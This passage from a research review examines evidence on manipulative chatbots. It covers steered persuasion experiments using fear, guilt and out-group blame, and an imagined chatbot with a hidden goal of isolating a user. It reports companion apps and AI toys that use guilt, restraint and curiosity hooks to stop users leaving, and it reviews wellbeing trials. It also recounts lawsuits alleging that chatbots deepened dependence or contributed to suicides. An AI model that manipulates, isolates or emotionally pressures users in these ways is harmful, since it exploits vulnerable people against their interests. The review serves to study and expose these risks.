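When Akbulut and colleagues looked for a link between tactics and results, more manipulative cues did not reliably bring more influence. In the policy conversations, they counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and hostility toward an out-group were the most common. Yet the explicitly steered chatbot had no significant advantage on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, it did significantly better than the non-explicitly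 steered one in three of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

The type of cue may matter more than the number. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when a policy conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot blamed an out-group or cast doubt on what other people and institutions had told them. If this second result holds outside politics, a chatbot might turn a user against a friend more easily by questioning the friend's honesty than by frightening the user.

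These are correlations, and cause could run the other way. A chatbot may use fear and guilt when a participant is already resisting, which would make the tactics look ineffective even if they helped slightly. Another language model identified the cues. It was about 95% accurate on clear cases but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

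The evidence suggests that pleasant tactics work better than unpleasant ones for an adversary who wants to influence a decision. The earlier trial by Zhan and Such is consistent with this, since the best way to obtain personal information was to keep people's sense of risk low. None of this research is conclusive, because no team randomly assigned chatbots with the same goal to use either only fear or only praise.

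A pleasant conversation can still leave the user worse off. Suppose the user with the silent friend asks what to do, and a chatbot with a hidden goal of isolating the user replies that someone so loyal deserves better and has every right to stop making an effort. The user may feel comforted that evening, and a mood questionnaire given right after the conversation would record an improvement, but the user may lose the friend by the end of the month. Something similar happened in Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, where a mostly pleasant chatbot talked people into withdrawal, venting or self-blame.

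### Does the goal need to be hidden?

An adversary might not need much secrecy to influence people's choices with a chatbot. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. The influence was just as strong when the researchers presented the chatbot as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

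A chatbot that discloses its interest is not manipulating anyone by the hidden-aim test, but one such chatbot still led people to make a clear mistake. The disclosure may have failed because it was too general. People who know that a bank has an interest in their decision may still not suspect that its chatbot is recommending the worse of two funds. If the same is true of companion chatbots, a notice that the operator profits from long conversations would do little to help a user who is deciding whether to keep chatting or go out with friends.

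### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate a hostile chatbot's influence. People have little reason to think hard about a hypothetical purchase, and the products, funds and supplements were all invented, so participants had no experience of them to compare with what the chatbot said. Akbulut and colleagues also barred participants from leaving the browser window during the experiment, whereas a real customer could read reviews, ask a relative or wait a week. The small changes in donations and investments suggest that chatbots influence people less when they have to spend money than when they only give an opinion.

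Using paid volunteers could bias the results in either direction. They had to keep talking for a minimum number of turns, whereas a user who suspected a sales pitch could close the app. Sabour and colleagues also paid a bonus to the top 10% of participants, partly for the quality of their conversations, which would have encouraged people to engage with the chatbot's suggestions. But people who often take part in online studies learn to expect deception, which may make them more suspicious than ordinary users.

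Because the sessions were short, the experiments probably overstate how long one conversation's influence lasts and understate what an adversary could do with many conversations. Participants gave their final ratings immediately, when the chatbot's arguments were fresh, and some would probably have changed their minds again by the next day. But ten exchanges are too few to build the trust that a companion chatbot might earn over months, or to repeat a suggestion until it becomes familiar.

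Ethical precautions are more likely to have made the effects look too small. Shen and colleagues avoided goals that could do serious harm, so their results don't show how people would respond to worse ones. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. Among their participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful shifts in the financial scenarios. The association was weak and did not appear in the emotional scenarios, but it suggests that the excluded group might have been easier to influence. Companion chatbots attract many lonely or unhappy people, so the average effect on healthy volunteers could be well below the effect on the users an adversary would target.

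The made-up scenarios may also have weakened appeals to fear and guilt. A participant reading about someone else's quarrel has no friend to lose and has done nothing to feel guilty about, while a compliment on their good judgement works as well as it would anywhere else. The apparent advantage of pleasant tactics could therefore be smaller in ordinary life, or disappear.

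## Do companion apps already use guilt and fear to keep users talking?

Several popular companion apps answer a goodbye with lines that make leaving feel rude, unkind or premature. The best evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two co-authors recorded how six apps replied to departing users, then tested similar replies on American adults. The replies kept people chatting, mainly by making them curious or angry, and guilt seems to have had little effect. The researchers modelled their experiments on these commercial apps, not on a hostile operator.

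### What the apps say to someone who is leaving

A goodbye is useful to an operator because it signals that the user is about to leave while there is still time to respond. Most people don't say one, though. The researchers searched old conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl", and found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer collections. In very long conversations the share could exceed half, which may be partly because a longer conversation has more chances to include one of these expressions.

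The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a companion. They then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, always with a new account or conversation so that earlier chats could not affect the result. Only the replies came from real products, although the paper's abstract calls the 1,200 farewells "real". Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and almost always agreed.

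| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
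| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the previous subject | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes and Talkie to 57%. The rates were lower for Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company formally committed to social aims, and the researchers had included it because they expected it to behave differently.

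Accounts of the study give different overall rates. The latest version of the paper gives 37.4%, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. An earlier version gave 43%, and the current one still refers to "nearly half" in its closing discussion. The older figure may have left out Chai, since the other four apps average 43.4%, but the paper does not say so. These averages weight every app equally, regardless of how many users it has, so 37.4% is not the chance that a typical user will get such a reply.

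The definition of manipulation is also broad. The most common tactic was a reply like "You're leaving already?", which many hosts say to guests out of politeness. Claims of hurt and attempts at restraint are harder to excuse, but they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies.

### Why people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The program then had them send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could end the chat at once by pressing a prominent button, or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but did not tell them in advance.

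The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
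| Too soon to leave | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people for longer than the ordinary one. (The Harvard Gazette reports that all six tactics worked, but the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye.) The study's best-known result, that manipulation can increase engagement by up to 14 times, comes from the number of messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply:

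$$\frac{3.60 - 0.23}{0.23} \approx 14.7$$

This number is so large mainly because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective reply added a little over three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation. In that reply, the chatbot promised to say one more thing, so participants who wanted to hear it more or less had to write back.

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt on reading the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out reply worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they protested briefly. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and people rated their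 feelings from memory.

The tactics' names are a little misleading. "Fear of missing out" mostly made people curious, and the experiment did not measure fear or anxiety. Guilt did not keep people talking when Jessie claimed to exist only for them. The researchers had partly expected this, since guilt usually depends on an established relationship and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might well feel guilty.

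The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot, Jessie, had just described grabbing them by the arm. About 15% reacted negatively. Restraint drew the most hostility, including "Are you threatening me?" When Jessie pleaded with one person, they told it that it was about to stop existing. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude.

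Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that nearly all users know they are talking to a machine, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

Another experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 people, tested whether the fear-of-missing-out reply works only after a long conversation. The reply had the same effect after five minutes as after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. This shows that the tactic can work without closeness, but not that closeness is irrelevant, because both conversations were very short compared with a real companionship.

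### What it costs the company

The replies most likely to upset people are also the most likely to drive them away. Replies that claimed hurt or tried to restrain the user raised the intention to quit by more than 24 points. They also made people much more inclined to criticise the app to others, and more likely to think someone should sue the company. The fear-of-missing-out reply had none of these effects, although it kept people chatting longest.

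De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation, but readers in his own research rated all five replies, including that one, as significantly more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They apparently noticed the manipulation but did not mind it enough to want to leave. Noticing may still offer some protection, since a 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* says that people were less likely to stay out of curiosity when they sensed an intention to manipulate them.

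These estimates come from people who read a single exchange on an invented app called Companiona. They had no companion to lose, and people who say they intend to quit may not do so. Real users who are fond of a companion might forgive more.

### What a hostile operator could do with it

An operator could evidently make people angry with one line after a few minutes of conversation. The participants were ordinary adults, not chosen for being lonely or unwell, and De Freitas warned in the Harvard Gazette that no one should feel immune.

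But the tactics that angered users were worse at keeping them. Claiming to be hurt was among the most off-putting of the five tactics and kept people for the shortest time. The most effective tactic relied on curiosity rather than distress. A hostile operator would therefore find it hard to keep the users it upset, though the study did not include people already attached to a companion.

Nor did it look for lasting harm. The researchers asked about feelings only once, just after the chat, and did not ask about sadness. The nearest thing to evidence of deeper distress is anecdotal. Some participants discussed the first experiment on Reddit, where they called Jessie clingy and possessive, and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened to kill herself if he left. For someone with that history, a single line might hurt far more than the averages suggest. The researchers call for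 studies of repeated exposure and of teenagers. (A later section covers what months of companion use do to people.)

### Did the companies intend it?

Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* infers from the study that the apps' creators are trying to prolong conversations. They have a motive, since the five apps make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which all benefit from longer use. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be normal behaviour for these apps rather than something that develops in long relationships. Flourish shows that a companion app can work without such replies.

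The paper does not establish what causes the behaviour. It could come from the operators' instructions, from training that rewards long conversations, or from an unnoticed side effect of training. Commercial motives also explain the differences between apps poorly. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation and Chai had the lowest of the five.

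Some of the replies may also reflect how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises that its users create them. A user who writes a jealous boyfriend should expect him to object when someone leaves. The company would still benefit from the extra minutes and decide which characters to show, but it might not have written or even seen the reply.

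### Toys, complaints and a company's reply

Independent tests have found similar behaviour in products for young children. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, compared how three AI toys reacted when a researcher tried to leave: Miko 3, a small robot with a screen; Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy; and Grok, a Curio toy that shares its name with xAI's chatbot.

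Miko 3 did the most to keep users from leaving. When a researcher asked "Can I go now?", it showed a scared expression, covered its face with its hands, rocked from side to side and suggested another activity. When asked how it would feel if the user left, it said it would be very sad. When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Curio's Grok once responded to a goodbye with "Oh, no. Bummer" and suggested doing something fun together. At other times, both toys let the researcher go without objecting. Kumma only said it would be there whenever the user wanted to talk.

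Murray and colleagues quote these exchanges but don't count how often each kind occurred, and adults held the conversations, so the tests don't show how common such exchanges are or how they affect children. One of the questions also invited a sad answer. The researchers say it is unclear whether the nursery rhyme was meant to draw children back in. Miko 3 may have misunderstood, since it misheard other things during the tests. Its other methods of keeping children engaged were plainly deliberate. It gave them "gems" for playing every day, and it sometimes suggested stories on screen that required a paid subscription.

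Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13 and reached a similar conclusion. It rated the overall risk of AI toys as unacceptable, partly because of design features that create emotional attachment.

In response to the PIRG findings, Curio said that it had "meticulously designed" its safeguards, that it encouraged parents to monitor conversations, and that its team was working on the problems PIRG had raised, according to The Republic's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. Curio was responding to the whole investigation, which also covered dangerous household objects and privacy, and did not explain why a toy would discourage a child from leaving.

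The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025), an opinion article, reports that technology ethics groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the psychological effects of Replika's chatbots. The complaint is an allegation, so it adds little to the evidence on manipulative farewells. The article also describes work by Tomasz Hollanek, an ethicist at the University of Cambridge, who wants developers to build in pauses and checks that make it harder for users to form an intense attachment. Manipulative farewells work against this by making it harder to leave.

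Luria and her colleagues at CDT treat these farewells as one example of a dark pattern, a design that nudges users toward what suits the company. CDT's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) groups such designs under headings that include false emotional connection and coercive ways of making money. According to MediaWell, the full list has 37 entries and covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as companions. CDT compiled it by reviewing earlier research on other digital products and asking which patterns could carry over to chatbots, so it describes what companies could do. For most of the 37, nobody has yet counted how often chatbots use them, as De Freitas and his co-authors did for goodbyes.

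## What do months of companion use do to wellbeing?

Talking to a friendly chatbot every day for a month seems to make little difference to most people's mental health, although some become attached enough to feel sad when the conversations end. This evidence comes mainly from randomised trials that lasted three or four weeks. In surveys, people who chose to use chatbots for company tend to be lonelier or less happy than others, but a survey can't easily show whether the chatbot is the cause.

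The trials used chatbots that were friendly, neutral or at worst cold, and the surveys covered ordinary commercial products. Any harm they found was therefore either unintended or a result of commercial design.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested the five versions of their steered chatbot, from cold to very warm, on a group of British adults representative of the population in age, gender and race. In their main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. In another trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned which version people got, whether they discussed their own emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

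In a survey before the main trial, a third of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version of the chatbot scored 6 points higher than people with a cold one. Sadness also grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of that increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

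Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, halfway between the unsteered model and the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine shows too much emotion or claims to have lived through things. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from their unsteered model to their warmest one. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be fairly close to the level of warmth that makes people most attached.

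People grew more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. After the first session, participants with a warm version rated it 11 points more engaging than those with a cold version rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people with cold versions had come to like them more.

For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of the week rose over the month while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They express the added risk from warmth as a *number needed to harm* (NNH), the number of people who would have to use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show this pattern:

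$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk}_{\text{warm}} - \text{risk}_{\text{cold}}} = 23$$

The two risks therefore differed by 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. The difference between people who discussed personal matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one was about 9 points. But dependence is a strong word for this pattern, which includes any increase in sadness over time, however slight, and doesn't show that anyone had trouble stopping.

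At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% chose it. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of the goodbyes. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

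### What happened to their health

Participants also completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contacts and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. People with warm and cold versions had the same emotional health at the end, and any true difference was probably within 0.05 standard deviations. People with warm versions scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on social health, which could easily be due to chance. Giving the chatbot a memory made no detectable difference to either score.

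A gap of 0.05 standard deviations is tiny, so the trial is good evidence that a month of extra warmth has little effect on the average person's wellbeing. The trial can't rule out serious harm to a few people, because their bad outcomes would barely change the average of such a large group.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. The researchers checked whether this was a real decline by comparing both groups with people who had only one session. Those who discussed their emotional lives had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who discussed policy were about 0.09 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that talking about personal problems with a chatbot may be a missed opportunity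 rather than a direct harm. The evidence is thin, since it again relies on comparing people across the two trials, and the range printed beside the 0.09 figure (0.08 to 0.25) looks like a misprint.

People felt about 2.5 points more positive just after a conversation with a warm version than after one with a cold version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

### Voice, topic and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and also to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

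People who used either voice finished the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. All these differences were very small, with coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and between 0.06 and 0.11 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5.

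These differences are also less certain than random assignment would suggest, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people talked. The type of chatbot affected how long they talked, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. The adjustment therefore treats an unusually keen person who typed for six minutes a day as comparable to a typical user of the expressive voice, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

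Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, after allowing for their scores at the start. Daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign how long each person talked. People who were having a bad month may simply have talked more.

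Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that, because everyone had a chatbot, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Of these, 155 finished. Replika had no significant effect on their loneliness, their social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

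With fewer than 80 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. The trial's results therefore make a large effect unlikely but provide little evidence about small ones.

Replika users reported a stronger desire to connect with people after one and two weeks, though not after three. Guingrich and Graziano present this as a desire to socialise. But they asked whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to "right now", and someone who felt neglected would also say yes. The result could mean that Replika made people more sociable or that it left them wanting something it had not provided.

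Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of the Replika users had kept chatting, compared with 40 word-game players who had kept playing. Evidently, not everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. But these volunteers had not sought out a companion, and people who download one themselves may be more likely to keep it.

### Experiments in which chatbots helped

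Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week-long study, participants consistently felt less lonely after using a companion. People underestimated how much it would help.

This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that the improvement in mood faded. A conversation, like a good film, can make someone feel better for an evening without changing how lonely they are a month later.

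The evidence of lasting benefit is better for chatbots that researchers or health services designed as treatment. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* reviewed trials with adolescents and young adults. It found a small reduction in negative affect (0.27 standard deviations) and larger ones in symptoms of depression (0.43) and anxiety (0.37). Some of the comparison groups were on a waiting list or only answered questionnaires, which tends to make any treatment look more effective.

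These results don't transfer easily to Replika or ChatGPT, because the most reliable benefits came from chatbots that select prewritten replies, and the evidence for chatbots that generate their own text was inconclusive. The results do show that conversations with a machine can change how people feel for longer than an evening, at least when designers plan the conversations for that purpose.

### How lonely people can make chatbots look harmful

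Suppose a survey of 1,000 people produces these invented results:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion chatbot | 120 | 140 | 46% |
| Don't use one | 180 | 560 | 24% |

Companion chatbots may have no effect on loneliness, even though users are almost twice as likely to be lonely as non-users. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people were already lonely before companion chatbots existed, and that 40% of the lonely people and 20% of everyone else then started using them. There would be 120 lonely users and 140 other users, as in the table, although nobody's loneliness had changed.

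Suppose instead that only 243 people were lonely at first, and that 260 people took up a chatbot for reasons unrelated to loneliness. About 63 of those 260 would already have been lonely. If the chatbots then made another 57 users lonely, the survey would produce the same table, with 120 lonely users and 180 lonely people among the rest, even though the chatbots had done considerable harm.

A single survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people turn to chatbots. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps, because it shows whether users became lonelier after they started, but something else could still have caused the change. A person whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, and would have felt just as isolated without it. Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not solves this problem, because both groups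 will include roughly the same number of people with failing marriages.

### People who chose a companion

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Of the participants, 237 also shared their conversations, totaling more than 460,000 messages.

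Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot using words such as "friend" or "partner". Companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing however the researchers identified it, including from the conversations themselves. More intense chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing in the survey, but not in the analysis based on conversations. The measure of intensity also reflected pride in using chatbots, so it may partly capture enthusiasm.

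The link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among people who were more willing to tell the chatbot personal things. In the main analysis, the difference in wellbeing between people who used the app mainly for companionship and everyone else was

$$\text{difference} = -0.28 - 0.38\,d$$

where *d* is a person's willingness to disclose, in standard deviations above the average. For someone of average willingness, companionship went with a wellbeing score 0.28 lower. For someone one standard deviation above average, it was 0.66 lower, and for someone one standard deviation below, the difference had disappeared.

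Confiding in other people usually goes with better wellbeing, so this result attracted attention. But it depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, and there was no significant effect when the researchers used people's descriptions of the relationship instead. The conversations also suggest that people who confide a great deal in a chatbot may be unhappy because of whatever they are confiding, rather than because of the chatbot. Where people disclosed a lot, 61% of conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

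Zhang and colleagues point out that people with low wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to use them heavily. They are more careful about implying cause than Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. They also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from the app, but found no sign that it made up for the lack of human company.

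Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, ran the longest study, surveying adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

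People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Loneliness seems to lead people to chatbots, which in turn seem to make them lonelier.

Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted later isolation only when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that even small increases in use made a difference to loneliness, but an observational study cannot establish that effect.

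Other observational studies disagree about how users fare. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) analysed Reddit posts and found more signs of loneliness and depression among Replika users than in comparison groups. But in *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), 82% of companion users described only positive effects on themselves, and 5% described only negative ones. Both samples are skewed, since people in distress may be more likely to post on Reddit, and a survey of current users misses anyone who disliked the chatbot and deleted it.

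### Attachment, dependence or addiction?

Researchers use "attachment", "emotional dependence" and "addiction" for overlapping things. Attachment can be harmless, as it usually is between friends. Emotional dependence is narrower, since it involves distress at losing the chatbot, and Fang and colleagues' scale for it also covers feeling a need for the chatbot. Addiction usually implies losing control and damage to the rest of someone's life.

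How often someone uses a chatbot doesn't show whether they depend on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can chat equally often even if one does it for fun and the other depends on it to cope with distress.

Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, reviewed studies of problematic AI use and found that the field is fragmented and needs clearer concepts and better questionnaires. Many of the studies borrow criteria for addiction from research on gambling, gaming or the internet, but addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* argues that researchers should not call heavy use an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control. It reports at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled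 on criteria for substance use.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do use the term "addiction" in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They apply it to problems that users themselves report, and distinguish between escapist role-play, artificial companionship and endless pursuit of information. Their work helps describe what people struggle with, but it doesn't show how common these problems are.

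The choice of questionnaire can make dependence look common or rare. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, however, the average score for emotional dependence after a week was 1.45 on a scale whose lowest score is 1. Most participants in that trial had never used a companion chatbot, which may explain part of the gap, but a label such as "light dependence" can also include many people who are fine.

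### From friendly chatbots to hostile ones

These studies show how much power an adversary might gain over people before mistreating them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of short conversations left some ordinary adults sad to lose a chatbot. Participants also felt comfortable sharing personal information with it, rating their comfort at 68 out of 100 on average across all versions. An adversary could exploit both the attachment and what people confided. However, the average effect on attachment was modest, and participants had signed up for a study they knew would end.

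The cold versions were the closest any of these trials came to testing an unpleasant chatbot. People who used them did not end up in measurably worse health than people who used the warm ones, so unfriendliness alone may do little lasting damage when people use a chatbot for ten minutes a day. But the cold versions were formal and polite, which is very different from belittling people or turning them against their friends. One small result suggests that coldness hurts more at an emotional moment. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative toward it afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

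People enjoyed the warm versions less with repetition. Their distress at a hostile chatbot might fade too, but trials of friendly chatbots can't show whether it would.

The surveys are more useful for showing whom an adversary could reach. An adversary who ran a companion app would not have to search for vulnerable people, because its users are more likely than other people to be lonely and short of close friends, and some already confide their worst troubles to it. This is true whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek out companions, though the difference matters a great deal to parents and regulators.

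Guingrich and Graziano found no greater effects among their more vulnerable participants, meaning those with worse mental health, more loneliness or lower self-esteem. But the Replika group included only 31 of these participants, and Replika was designed to be nice to them.

A month-long trial of a hostile chatbot would be unethical, so researchers are looking for other methods. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University studying how unhealthy attachments develop. The team is reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating long conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Neither method can fully replace a trial, because court cases are likely to involve unusually severe harm and simulated users don't always react as real people do.

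## What is known about delusions, self-harm and suicide after chatbot use?

Some people have developed delusions or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots that agreed with them or claimed to love them. No one appears to have set up the chatbot to hurt the user in any of the well-documented cases. The harm was either unintended or, as many bereaved families allege, a result of commercial design. Chat logs show fairly well what the chatbots wrote, but it is much harder to tell how much their replies contributed to the delusions or deaths.

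### The deaths and the lawsuits

The first case to attract wide attention was in Belgium. In March 2023, the newspaper *La Libre* reported the death by suicide of a health researcher in his thirties who had become extremely anxious about climate change. For six weeks he had confided in Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai. In messages the newspaper described, Eliza claimed that he loved it more than his wife and wrote about living with him in paradise. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. The messages give her account some support, but no court appears to have examined it.

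In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February at 14, after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the product was defective and had made him dependent on it. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a court will probably never decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

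Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

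*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. In February 2026, a judge combined it with 11 other cases and paused them all until the court system assigned a judge to handle them together (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The plaintiffs attribute the harm to one model, GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them.

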